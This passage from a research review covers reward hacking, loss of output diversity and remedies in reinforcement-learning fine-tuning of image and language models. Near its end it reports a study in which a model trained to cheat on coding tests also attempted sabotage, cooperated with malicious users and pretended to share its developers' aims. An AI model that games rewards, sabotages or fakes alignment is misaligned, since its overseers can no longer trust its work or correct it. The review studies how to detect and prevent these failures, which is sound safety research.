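| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| Grounding DINO | 58% | 143 |
| ORM | 56% | 149 |
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, because an object detector still recognises a five-legged chair as a chair. A model trained on these rewards therefore receives little or no penalty for drawing the fifth leg.

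ArtifactReward is the researchers' own addition. It asks an existing vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is

p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of the two replies. The researchers did not train this model. They used about 200 example images to improve the wording of the question, with software that repeatedly examined the mistakes, proposed new wordings and kept the best.

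They then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and had GPT-4o rate the realism of the results on WISE, a set of test prompts. These are the ratings for the two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 and 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
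| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

By this measure, the smaller model became more realistic under every reward, even those that encouraged odd colours and shapes. The larger model started out better and became less realistic under either HPS or Grounding DINO. A flawed reward can therefore improve a weak model, probably because the model has many other faults to correct. ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but lowered the smaller HPS model's aesthetic rating from 0.612 to 0.547. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward may miss some of the same artefacts, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

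### A reward for legible text

Automatic checks cause similar problems. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to put legible text in pictures, such as a particular name on a shop sign. Text-recognition software read each picture, and the reward was the accuracy of the text.

After 600 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images were noisy and had blurred backgrounds. Their average score from HPSv3, a newer preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and their GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Images generated from the same prompt also became more alike, with the average distance between their embeddings falling from 21.8 to 18.2.

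Part of the damage came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences between similar outputs. Leaving it out raised the HPSv3 score to 8.32 and the diversity score to 19.4, with almost no loss of text accuracy. Both scores were still well below the original model's.

### Slower exploitation with a KL penalty

With a penalty of β = 0.01, the HPSv3 score after 600 steps was 9.89, slightly above the original model's, and diversity was 21.3. However, text accuracy had reached only 0.86, so this result does not show that the penalty would have preserved quality at an accuracy of 0.93.

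Comparing runs at the same reward score is fairer. Liang and colleagues did this in May 2026 and concluded that a KL penalty mainly changes how long exploitation takes. Runs with a penalty gained reward more slowly, but their pictures had similar flaws once they reached the same score as runs without one. With a preference model as the reward, the flaws were recurring styles, colours and layouts, and with GenEval, the right objects appeared against bare or missing backgrounds. The comparison of pictures was qualitative, but it agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for text, where a stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve.

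One likely reason is that the penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes. GenEval gives no credit for a background, and a plain one probably makes objects easier to detect. A penalty on all drift makes it harder for the model to drop the background, but also harder for it to learn to draw four apples instead of three.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes two runs that trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, another preference model, and ended at almost the same reward. Plain GRPO reached 0.735, and GRPO with a weak penalty (β = 0.001) reached 0.741. Diversity fell from 0.647 in the original model to 0.376 without the penalty and 0.401 with it, so the penalty preserved less than a tenth of the diversity that plain GRPO lost.

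### Combining rewards

Adding a second reward can improve qualities that the first one doesn't measure. When Liang and colleagues trained a model on GenEval and HPS together, it still drew the right objects, but with richer backgrounds and more natural compositions. Shortcuts appeared later and were less severe. They could still dominate with enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

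Combining rewards also slows progress on each one. After 300 iterations with equal weights on GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well the image matches the prompt, the GenEval score was 0.924, compared with 0.976 when GenEval was the only reward. The HPS score was 0.313 instead of 0.364. Similarly, when He and colleagues gave text accuracy 80% of the weight and two general image scores 10% each, text accuracy rose much more slowly than with their own method.

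Adding more rewards does not help with a fault that none of them detects. In tests by Hong and colleagues, HPS and Grounding DINO each recognised artefacts only slightly better than chance, and a weighted sum of the two would probably do little better.

### GARDO

He and colleagues reasoned that only images with misleading rewards need a penalty. GARDO looks for these by comparing the training reward with two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward:

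uncertainty = (share of the batch the image beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two)

Suppose one image beats 95% of its batch on text accuracy but only 30% and 40% on the other two scores. Its uncertainty is 0.60, the difference between 95% and the 35% average of the other two. An image that beats 95%, 85% and 90% has an uncertainty of about 0.08. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, roughly 10% of each batch. The two extra models don't contribute to the reward, which avoids the slow progress of combined rewards.

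GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever their KL divergence passes a set limit, or after a fixed number of steps if it doesn't. This keeps the penalty from outweighing the reward, but it removes any limit on how far the policy can move from the original model.

The third part of GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. For example, two images with advantages of 1 and distances of 0.1 and 0.4 get new advantages of 0.1 and 0.4. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it doesn't reward a bad image for being unusual.

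He and colleagues compared the methods after 600 steps on legible text and 2,000 steps on GenEval:

| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
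| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

(The run with β = 0.01 also omits division by the standard deviation.) GARDO reached nearly the same rewards as GRPO without a penalty and kept far more of the original quality. Because the rewards are almost equal, this is a better result than the change of timescale that Liang and colleagues saw with an ordinary penalty.

Some exploitation remained with GARDO. The HPSv3 score on the GenEval task was still below the original model's. When training on legible text continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose to 0.96, but the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. GARDO may therefore delay some kinds of exploitation without preventing them.

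The choice of extra reward models is another weakness. Among the models Hong and colleagues tested, Aesthetic Score was one of the worst at recognising artefacts (42%), and ImageReward reached only 68%. A picture with a duplicated arm could easily score well on both and avoid the penalty, while an excellent picture in a style that both models rate poorly could receive it. GARDO's gains on these two scores are also weaker evidence than its gains on HPSv3, because GARDO used both models during training.

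GARDO did better than GRPO on outputs that the original model could hardly produce. He and colleagues trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a uniform penalty of β = 0.04 and 28% without a penalty, while GARDO reached 38%. The uniform penalty held GRPO back because it kept the model close to a reference model that lacked the skill. For eleven objects, GARDO's lead over GRPO without a penalty was smaller, at 18% to 15%.

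### DRIFT and its diversity reward

DRIFT, the method of Liu and colleagues, rewards each image for differing from the others in its group. They wanted to do this without changing which policy is best, so they used potential-based shaping. The potential of a noisy image is its diversity, d, and each denoising step earns

γ d(next image) − d(current image)

Over a whole path these terms cancel, except at the ends:

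total = γᵀ d(finished image) − d(starting noise)

Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero, so they only have to measure the diversity of the finished image. They prove that this kind of diversity reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But they found that a model could still exploit the reward at the expense of its main task, because noisy or off-target images look very different from everything else, so they cap the reward at 1.

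The cap can still be necessary even if the shaping theorem is correct, because DRIFT breaks the theorem's condition that every path must end at the same potential. DRIFT's final potential is the diversity of the finished image, and no reward comes after the last step to cancel it, so an ordinary diversity bonus remains, as with DIVER. The published proof doesn't account for this uncancelled potential.

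The bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose picture A has a reward of 1, picture B has a reward of 0.9, and the distance between them is 1. A policy that always makes A earns 1 and no diversity reward. A policy that makes each half the time earns 0.95 on average, and each of its pictures has an expected diversity of 0.5. With a weight of 0.5 on diversity and γ = 1, the mixed policy's total is 1.2, so it is better than always making A.

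The method depends on this effect because if the final potential were zero for every image, the extra rewards on every path would add up to zero, and the diversity reward would have no effect on GRPO.

The cap has a limited effect because GRPO then compares diversity within each group. Suppose seven pictures have diversities between 0.3 and 0.7, averaging 0.5, and a broken one has 2.0. Capping the broken picture's diversity at 1 halves its diversity reward. But the cap also lowers the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by, so the picture's diversity advantage falls only from about 2.6 to about 2.2. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the cap affected training stability more than the final result.

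DRIFT has two other parts. One adds random noise to the numerical encoding of the prompt during training, mostly in the early denoising steps, to encourage different layouts. The other generates twice as many images as training needs and keeps the half that look most alike. In a test with 16 images per prompt, training on the most similar 8 instead of all 16 raised diversity from 0.468 to 0.582 and reward from 0.536 to 0.730. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where training on the most diverse half of the answers worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute the DRIFT result to removing images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise narrow the model's range of outputs too quickly. Mathematics may differ because an unusual answer can still be checked for correctness, while an unusual image may just be defective.

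These are the main results with PickScore as the reward. Diversity is the average distance between images of the same prompt, measured with DreamSim, a network trained to judge visual similarity as people do:

| Training | Reward, SD 1.5 | Diversity, SD 1.5 | Reward, SD 3.5 | Diversity, SD 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.748 | 0.173 | 0.647 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.735 | 0.376 |
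| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.741 | 0.401 |
| GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.854 | 0.444 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.913 | 0.469 |

DRIFT had the highest reward and the most diversity of the trained models compared here, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 its diversity was only slightly above GARDO's and far below the original model's. DRIFT also used DreamSim in training. The largest gain in the abstract, 81% more diversity, is on a different measure, the share of the original model's range that remains after training. On that measure, DRIFT scored 0.17, the other trained models scored 0.07 to 0.14, and the original model scored 1. None of these measures would detect a misshapen hand, and a high PickScore is not evidence against reward exploitation when PickScore is the training reward.

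### Annealed guidance at sampling time

Jena and colleagues changed the sampling procedure and left the trained model unchanged. They argue that the early denoising steps determine the kind of picture and the later ones add detail. A KL penalty on every step therefore gives up some reward in the late steps, which no longer affect variety.

Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, mixes the predictions of the original and the reward-trained model at each step:

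prediction = γ(t) × original + (1 − γ(t)) × trained

The weight γ(t) (unrelated to the discount factor) starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The original model therefore determines the pose and background, and the trained model finishes the picture in the style that raises the reward. A user can change how quickly γ falls without retraining, but each new KL strength would require another training run.

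For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", Stable Diffusion XL trained with DRaFT on PickScore gave nearly the same pose and background every time. With annealed guidance, the poses and backgrounds varied again. In a study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes. They preferred the images made with annealed guidance to DRaFT's for variety and quality, and saw no loss in how well the images matched the prompt.

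The method assumes that a high-reward picture lies close to the one the original model has begun. This is usually true of style, since almost any composition can have better lighting. It may not be true of the number or position of objects, because the early steps fix these before the trained model takes over. Jena and colleagues accordingly found little improvement in how well images matched their prompts. Annealed guidance would probably not have helped the original model draw ten objects.

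Other methods also use the difference between early and late steps. DiverseGRPO (2026), a reward-training method, applies a stronger KL penalty in early denoising steps than in later ones. Condition-annealed sampling, which came before annealed guidance, adds noise to the prompt at the start of generation and gradually removes it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it raised the diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without reward training from 0.748 to 0.781 but lowered the PickScore reward from 0.265 to 0.232. Adding similar noise only when sampling from a reward-trained model made no noticeable difference, while adding it during training raised diversity by 3 to 15%, depending on the measure.

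## Whether the outputs are new, useful and reliable

Most of the scores so far came from the training reward or a measure close to it. These scores can't show whether training gave a model new abilities, whether its more unusual outputs are useful, or how reliable they are.

### The dispute over new abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes correct answers more common. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before this training.

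Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already write them. In their view, current reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, while distillation (training on a stronger model's solutions) can add new ones.

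Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes that came only after many attempts. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid solutions for 5 of the 6 problems that the researchers could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that most of the successes were genuine. Guessing is less likely to explain the programming results, because a guess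 seldom passes a full set of tests.

The main reply is that most training runs stop too early. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, with a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model. It reported gains on problems that the base model failed regardless of the number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model, using a curriculum that presents problems in a planned order.

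*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a view between these two positions. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose the most likely token. With 64 randomly sampled attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. However, it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability even before training. The paper also found that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, and that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

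### What pass@k can settle

Whether a base model "can" solve a problem depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 10. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 2.5% chance of success and the trained model is almost certain to succeed, so training seems to have added an ability. With 100,000 attempts, both models are almost certain to succeed, so training no longer seems to have added one.

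The surprise of a correct solution has fallen from 13.3 bits to 3.3, which is a large gain for anyone who wants outputs that are hard to reach.

Pass@k is also an average over problems. If training makes five problems solvable and ten others unsolvable, pass@k falls despite the five gains. A lower curve at large k is good evidence that the policy has lost variety, but ruling out gains requires comparing results problem by problem. DIVER's result on AIME 2024 compares only totals, and its lead of two problems over the original model could come from two lucky guesses.

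### A few decisive words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took a different approach to the dispute by adding parts of a trained model's behaviour to its base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested both versions on 120 AIME problems. At each step of their main experiment, they gave both models the same partial answer and sampled the next token from the base model, unless the two models' most likely tokens differed, in which case they used the trained model's token. The models differed at about 4% of tokens.

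| Who writes the answer | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

When the base model borrowed 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered about 90% of the gain in pass@1, with a margin of error from 77% to 109%. Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain. When the base model kept that opening but used its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, it reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of those choices.

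This favours the view that the base model had most of the necessary skills but rarely started with the right approach. But the borrowed tokens also changed the text that followed them. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's, so a small share of borrowed tokens can still change behaviour considerably.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether exaggerating the base model's preferences could match reinforcement learning. They sampled whole answers approximately in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. On the easier MATH-500 problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to do more than sharpen existing preferences, although problems with the sampling method may partly explain the weak results.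 Its AIME answers ended in repetition 13.1% of the time, about twice as often as in ordinary sampling.

With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Randomly choosing whole answers from one model or the other, in proportions that matched the combination's pass@1, also solved only about 61%. A policy can therefore keep most of the accuracy gain while losing less variety. The combination takes more compute because both models must run at every token, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool.

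### Training for research ideas

A research proposal is harder to check than the answer to a mathematics problem, because it may take years to prove useful. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write such proposals. "Night science" means the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the systematic testing of hypotheses.

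Given only the title of a grant from the US National Science Foundation, their model takes up to five actions. It can search for papers, simulate a debate, challenge an assumption, write, or stop. For the first three it also chooses a creativity level from 1 to 5. A level 1 search looks for work on the exact topic, while a level 5 search looks in distant fields. Training used GRPO on 4,414 grant titles, with a reward that depended only on the finished proposal:

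reward = (distance from earlier work + feasibility + relevance) / 3

A language model scored each part of the proposal, partly by comparing it with related papers. The plan's feasibility score was that of its lowest-scoring stage, because one impossible stage can ruin a project.

The real proposals behind the grants are not public, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 reconstruct them from summaries, outcome reports and later papers. They then measured how often a model's proposal beat the reconstruction. A model called SciJudge predicted which would earn more citations, and GPT-5.1 judged originality:

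| Model and training | Wins on predicted citations | Wins on originality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, levels change only the temperature | 11.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, same actions without levels | 24.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, full method with process rewards | 26.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, full method | 33.2% | 68.7% |

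Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning over several actions. The creativity levels added about 10 points on originality and 5 on citations, where the margins of error overlap. Describing each level in words worked much better than linking it to a temperature, so extra randomness was a poor substitute for instructions on how to be less obvious. Even the best model lost two thirds of its comparisons on predicted citations.

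The process reward scored each action for opening a new direction and for contributing to the final proposal, and it made up half of the total reward in the version that used it. Originality rose by 5 points and predicted citations fell by 4, but the margins of error overlap for both. Variety fell more clearly, from 0.94 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means an even spread over seven kinds of research idea. Without creativity levels, the same process reward reduced wins on originality from 46.6% to 6.5%.

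Two proposals for a grant on improving online video lectures illustrate the drawback. The one from the model without process rewards would turn a recording into a live session with questions and hints from software. The one from the model with process rewards had a more distinctive idea, software that makes deliberate mistakes for students to find, but it also included precise figures for improvements in learning that nobody had measured.

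The human evidence is limited to two experts who compared 33 pairs of proposals. Their choices matched SciJudge's 77% of the time and GPT-5.1's 72%. The study used these ratings to test the judges, not to measure how often people preferred the trained model's proposals. The pairs also included proposals from untrained Qwen and GPT-4.1. The judges nearly always rated these below the reconstructions, so agreement on those pairs was probably easier. Kargupta and colleagues used different models for training rewards and final judgements, which gives some protection against reward hacking. However, both the reward and the final judgement of originality relied on comparison with a closely related paper, so they may make the same errors.

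### Originality and usefulness

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, asked many more people, though about a method that involves no reward training. The method runs a model on creative instructions such as "Surprise me" and on plain ones such as "Be precise". It finds the weights that matter much more for the creative instructions than for the plain ones and multiplies them by a constant above 1.

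The researchers applied this to six models and recruited 720 people to rate the results. Each person rated ten answers, five from the altered model and five from the original, without knowing which was which. One task was to think of unusual uses for a common object, and the other to invent a challenge for a game show. For unusual uses, the altered models' answers scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on originality and 0.43 higher on surprise. For game-show challenges, they scored 0.40 higher on originality and 0.24 higher on overall creativity.

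But the unusual uses became less useful. A highly rated example was to hollow out a book, fit it with strips of wood and play it as a giant marimba. It scored well above average for originality and surprise but below average for usefulness.

The same tension appeared in the original models' answers, where usefulness had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. Schapiro and colleagues regard the loss of usefulness as an expected consequence of this trade-off. But a correlation of −0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, which leaves room for answers that are both original and useful. On a single measure of the best available trade-offs among originality, surprise and usefulness, the altered models scored 15% higher, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). The raters confirmed the gain in originality, but it remains unclear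 whether the method found better ideas or only less practical ones.

### Quality on unusual prompts

In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (October 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues propose measuring creativity as the quality of models' answers on unfamiliar material. For each prompt in a benchmark, they calculate the share of four-word sequences in the prompt and the models' answers that never appear in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then average the quality scores for the quarter of prompts with the highest shares. A reward model scores writing, and software checks the final answers to mathematics and factual questions.

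They tried ten ways of making models more creative, averaging over four models and several benchmarks. These are six of them, with the unmodified models for comparison:

| Method | Quality, all prompts | Quality, most novel quarter | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.506 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| Min-p sampling | 0.565 | 0.558 | 0.374 |
| Playing a persona | 0.442 | 0.421 | 0.484 |
| Temperature × 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.441 | 0.495 |
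| Temperature × 2 | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.610 |
| Creative Preference Optimization, supervised | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.543 |
| Creative Preference Optimization, DPO | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.560 |

Only min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one, improved quality on the unusual prompts, but it made the answers less novel. The two versions of Creative Preference Optimization produced the lowest-quality answers.

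That result is hard to reconcile with earlier studies, in which the method did better with both a reward model and human raters. The most likely explanation is that the model was trained on short answers to psychological tests and performed poorly on longer and more varied tasks. A method can therefore seem creative on tasks that resemble its training data but fail on others.

Wang, Huang and colleagues have some evidence that their measure tracks what people value. On a creative-writing benchmark, they ranked 26 models by quality on different groups of prompts and compared each ranking with one based on people's votes. On a scale where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation, the agreement was 0.39 and 0.33 for the two most novel groups and between 0.06 and 0.15 for the other three. But the people's ranking for creative writing was also close to their ranking for general ability, so the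 measure may partly reflect general ability rather than creativity.

New word sequences are also a weak sign of creativity. Saakyan and colleagues collected 8,618 expert annotations and found that about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for such novelty were not judged creative. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) cites this finding and reports that a sampling method favouring improbable words roughly doubled the share of new four-word sequences, with no detectable improvement in the ideas.

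### What model judges miss

Many of these results depend on language models as judges, whose errors can hide a real gain or create a false one. Fein and colleagues found that the best ready-made judge they tested agreed with people on 73% of pairs of creative texts. If its errors were random, a method that people preferred 60% of the time would win only about 55% of the judge's comparisons. Random errors cannot reverse a real difference in this way, only make it look smaller, but systematic errors can reverse it, for example if a judge favours long answers or mistakes strange wording for original thought.

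Ono Filho measured surprise in long texts written by base models with no reward training. The models soon fell into repetition or lists when they had to continue a single sentence for 4,500 tokens. To prevent this, the software penalised recently used words and inserted a new opening every few hundred tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". A language model then scored short passages from 0 to 10. Compared with the repetition penalty alone, adding the openings raised scores for surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points and scores for connections between distant ideas by 0.7 to 0.9.

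The first version of the study overestimated the effect. The judge credited the model with sentences that the software had inserted. Also, when the software reused the same four openings in rotation, the model often copied what it had written after the same opening earlier. When interruptions came every 150 to 300 tokens, 65 to 80% of the passages after them were mostly word-for-word copies. The judge was given only the preceding 600 tokens, which often did not include the original, and it gave the copies high marks for surprise and especially for connection.

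The corrected gains of 1.2 to 1.4 points come from the October 2026 revision, which scores only model-generated text. A repeat of the main comparison with ten new opening sentences confirmed the effect, but the passages still did not form a coherent document. In a bin-packing test, where software could measure the quality of each solution, interruptions produced three to four times as many valid and distinct methods, but the best method was no better than before.

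### Factual accuracy and consistency

Studies of novelty rewards mostly tested mathematics, general knowledge or the judged quality of writing. These tests do not show whether the claims in an original essay are true. In CreativityNeuro, Schapiro and colleagues tested a related method on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the altered models' accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on average.

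They then tried to protect factual knowledge by leaving unchanged any weights that were also important for MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. The researchers concluded that the same weights serve both creative and factual answers, though they acknowledged that their way of finding important weights could explain the result instead.

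MoDA, which rewards variety only above a quality threshold, made its model more accurate on general tests, so a loss of accuracy is not inevitable. MoDA and CreativityNeuro may differ in accuracy because of this threshold, or because CreativityNeuro changes weights without checking the resulting answers.

Outputs also need to be consistent when a question has one right answer. If a policy gives the correct answer 90% of the time when asked for a date, at least 18% of pairs of its answers will contradict each other. A narrower policy can still give the same wrong date every time, and entropy collapse can make a model more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Developers therefore need to ask factual questions repeatedly and measure accuracy and agreement separately, both with and without a request for creativity.

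### How reward hacking can spread

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task where the model learned it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, suggests that a model rewarded for many small shortcuts learns a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. It warns that this can develop into deception and interference with oversight. This is a hypothesis about what the network learns, and a shared habit of style, such as the spread of goblins in ChatGPT's outputs, would not require such a strategy.

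Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the more serious possibility in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers used extra training documents or instructions to teach a model ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, attempt sabotage and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded.

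Safety training on ordinary conversations restored good behaviour in conversation, but the problems persisted in longer tasks with software tools. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other bad behaviour in the same way. One interpretation is that the bad behaviour had spread because the model associated cheating with doing something forbidden, and the instruction removed that association.

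The experiment involved deliberate cheating on tests by a model with prior knowledge of the tricks, so it does not show that a policy which adds an irrelevant quiz question to collect a diversity bonus will later sabotage code. But the result is a good reason to test general behaviour after any run in which reward hacking occurred, even if the hack looked harmless.

### Checks during training

Most of these failures will not show up in the training curves alone. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source training library, that replaced each token's separate correction with one average for the whole answer. The loss fell normally and the policy seemed to improve, although the updates were wrong. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published description of the method.

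A second reward model that is not used in training can reveal over-optimisation when its scores start to fall while the training reward keeps rising. It needs different training data from the first and, if possible, a different starting model. If each model wrongly approves 20% of broken outputs and their errors are independent, both will approve only 4% of broken outputs. That figure stays at 20% if they make the same errors, because the second model then catches none of the broken outputs the first one missed.

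Measuring diversity requires many samples per prompt. If a policy gives one kind of answer 80% of the time, all four samples in a four-sample test will be of that kind in 41% of tests. With 16 samples, this happens in only 3% of tests. Measuring accuracy is not a substitute for measuring diversity. Bajaj cites a case from Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of measurement while diversity fell to less than a sixth of its starting level. Measuring diversity in both meaning and wording also helps.

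Finally, somebody has to read the outputs. If 1% of them have a particular fault, a reader who looks at 20 random outputs has an 82% chance of missing it, and must read 300 for a 95% chance of finding it. Reading the highest-scoring outputs is quicker, because successful hacks score highly. The mathematics answer padded with one-word steps, for example, would have been near the top. The outputs on which the two reward models disagree most are also worth reading, since they include both hacks and unusual good answers that one of the models scored too low.
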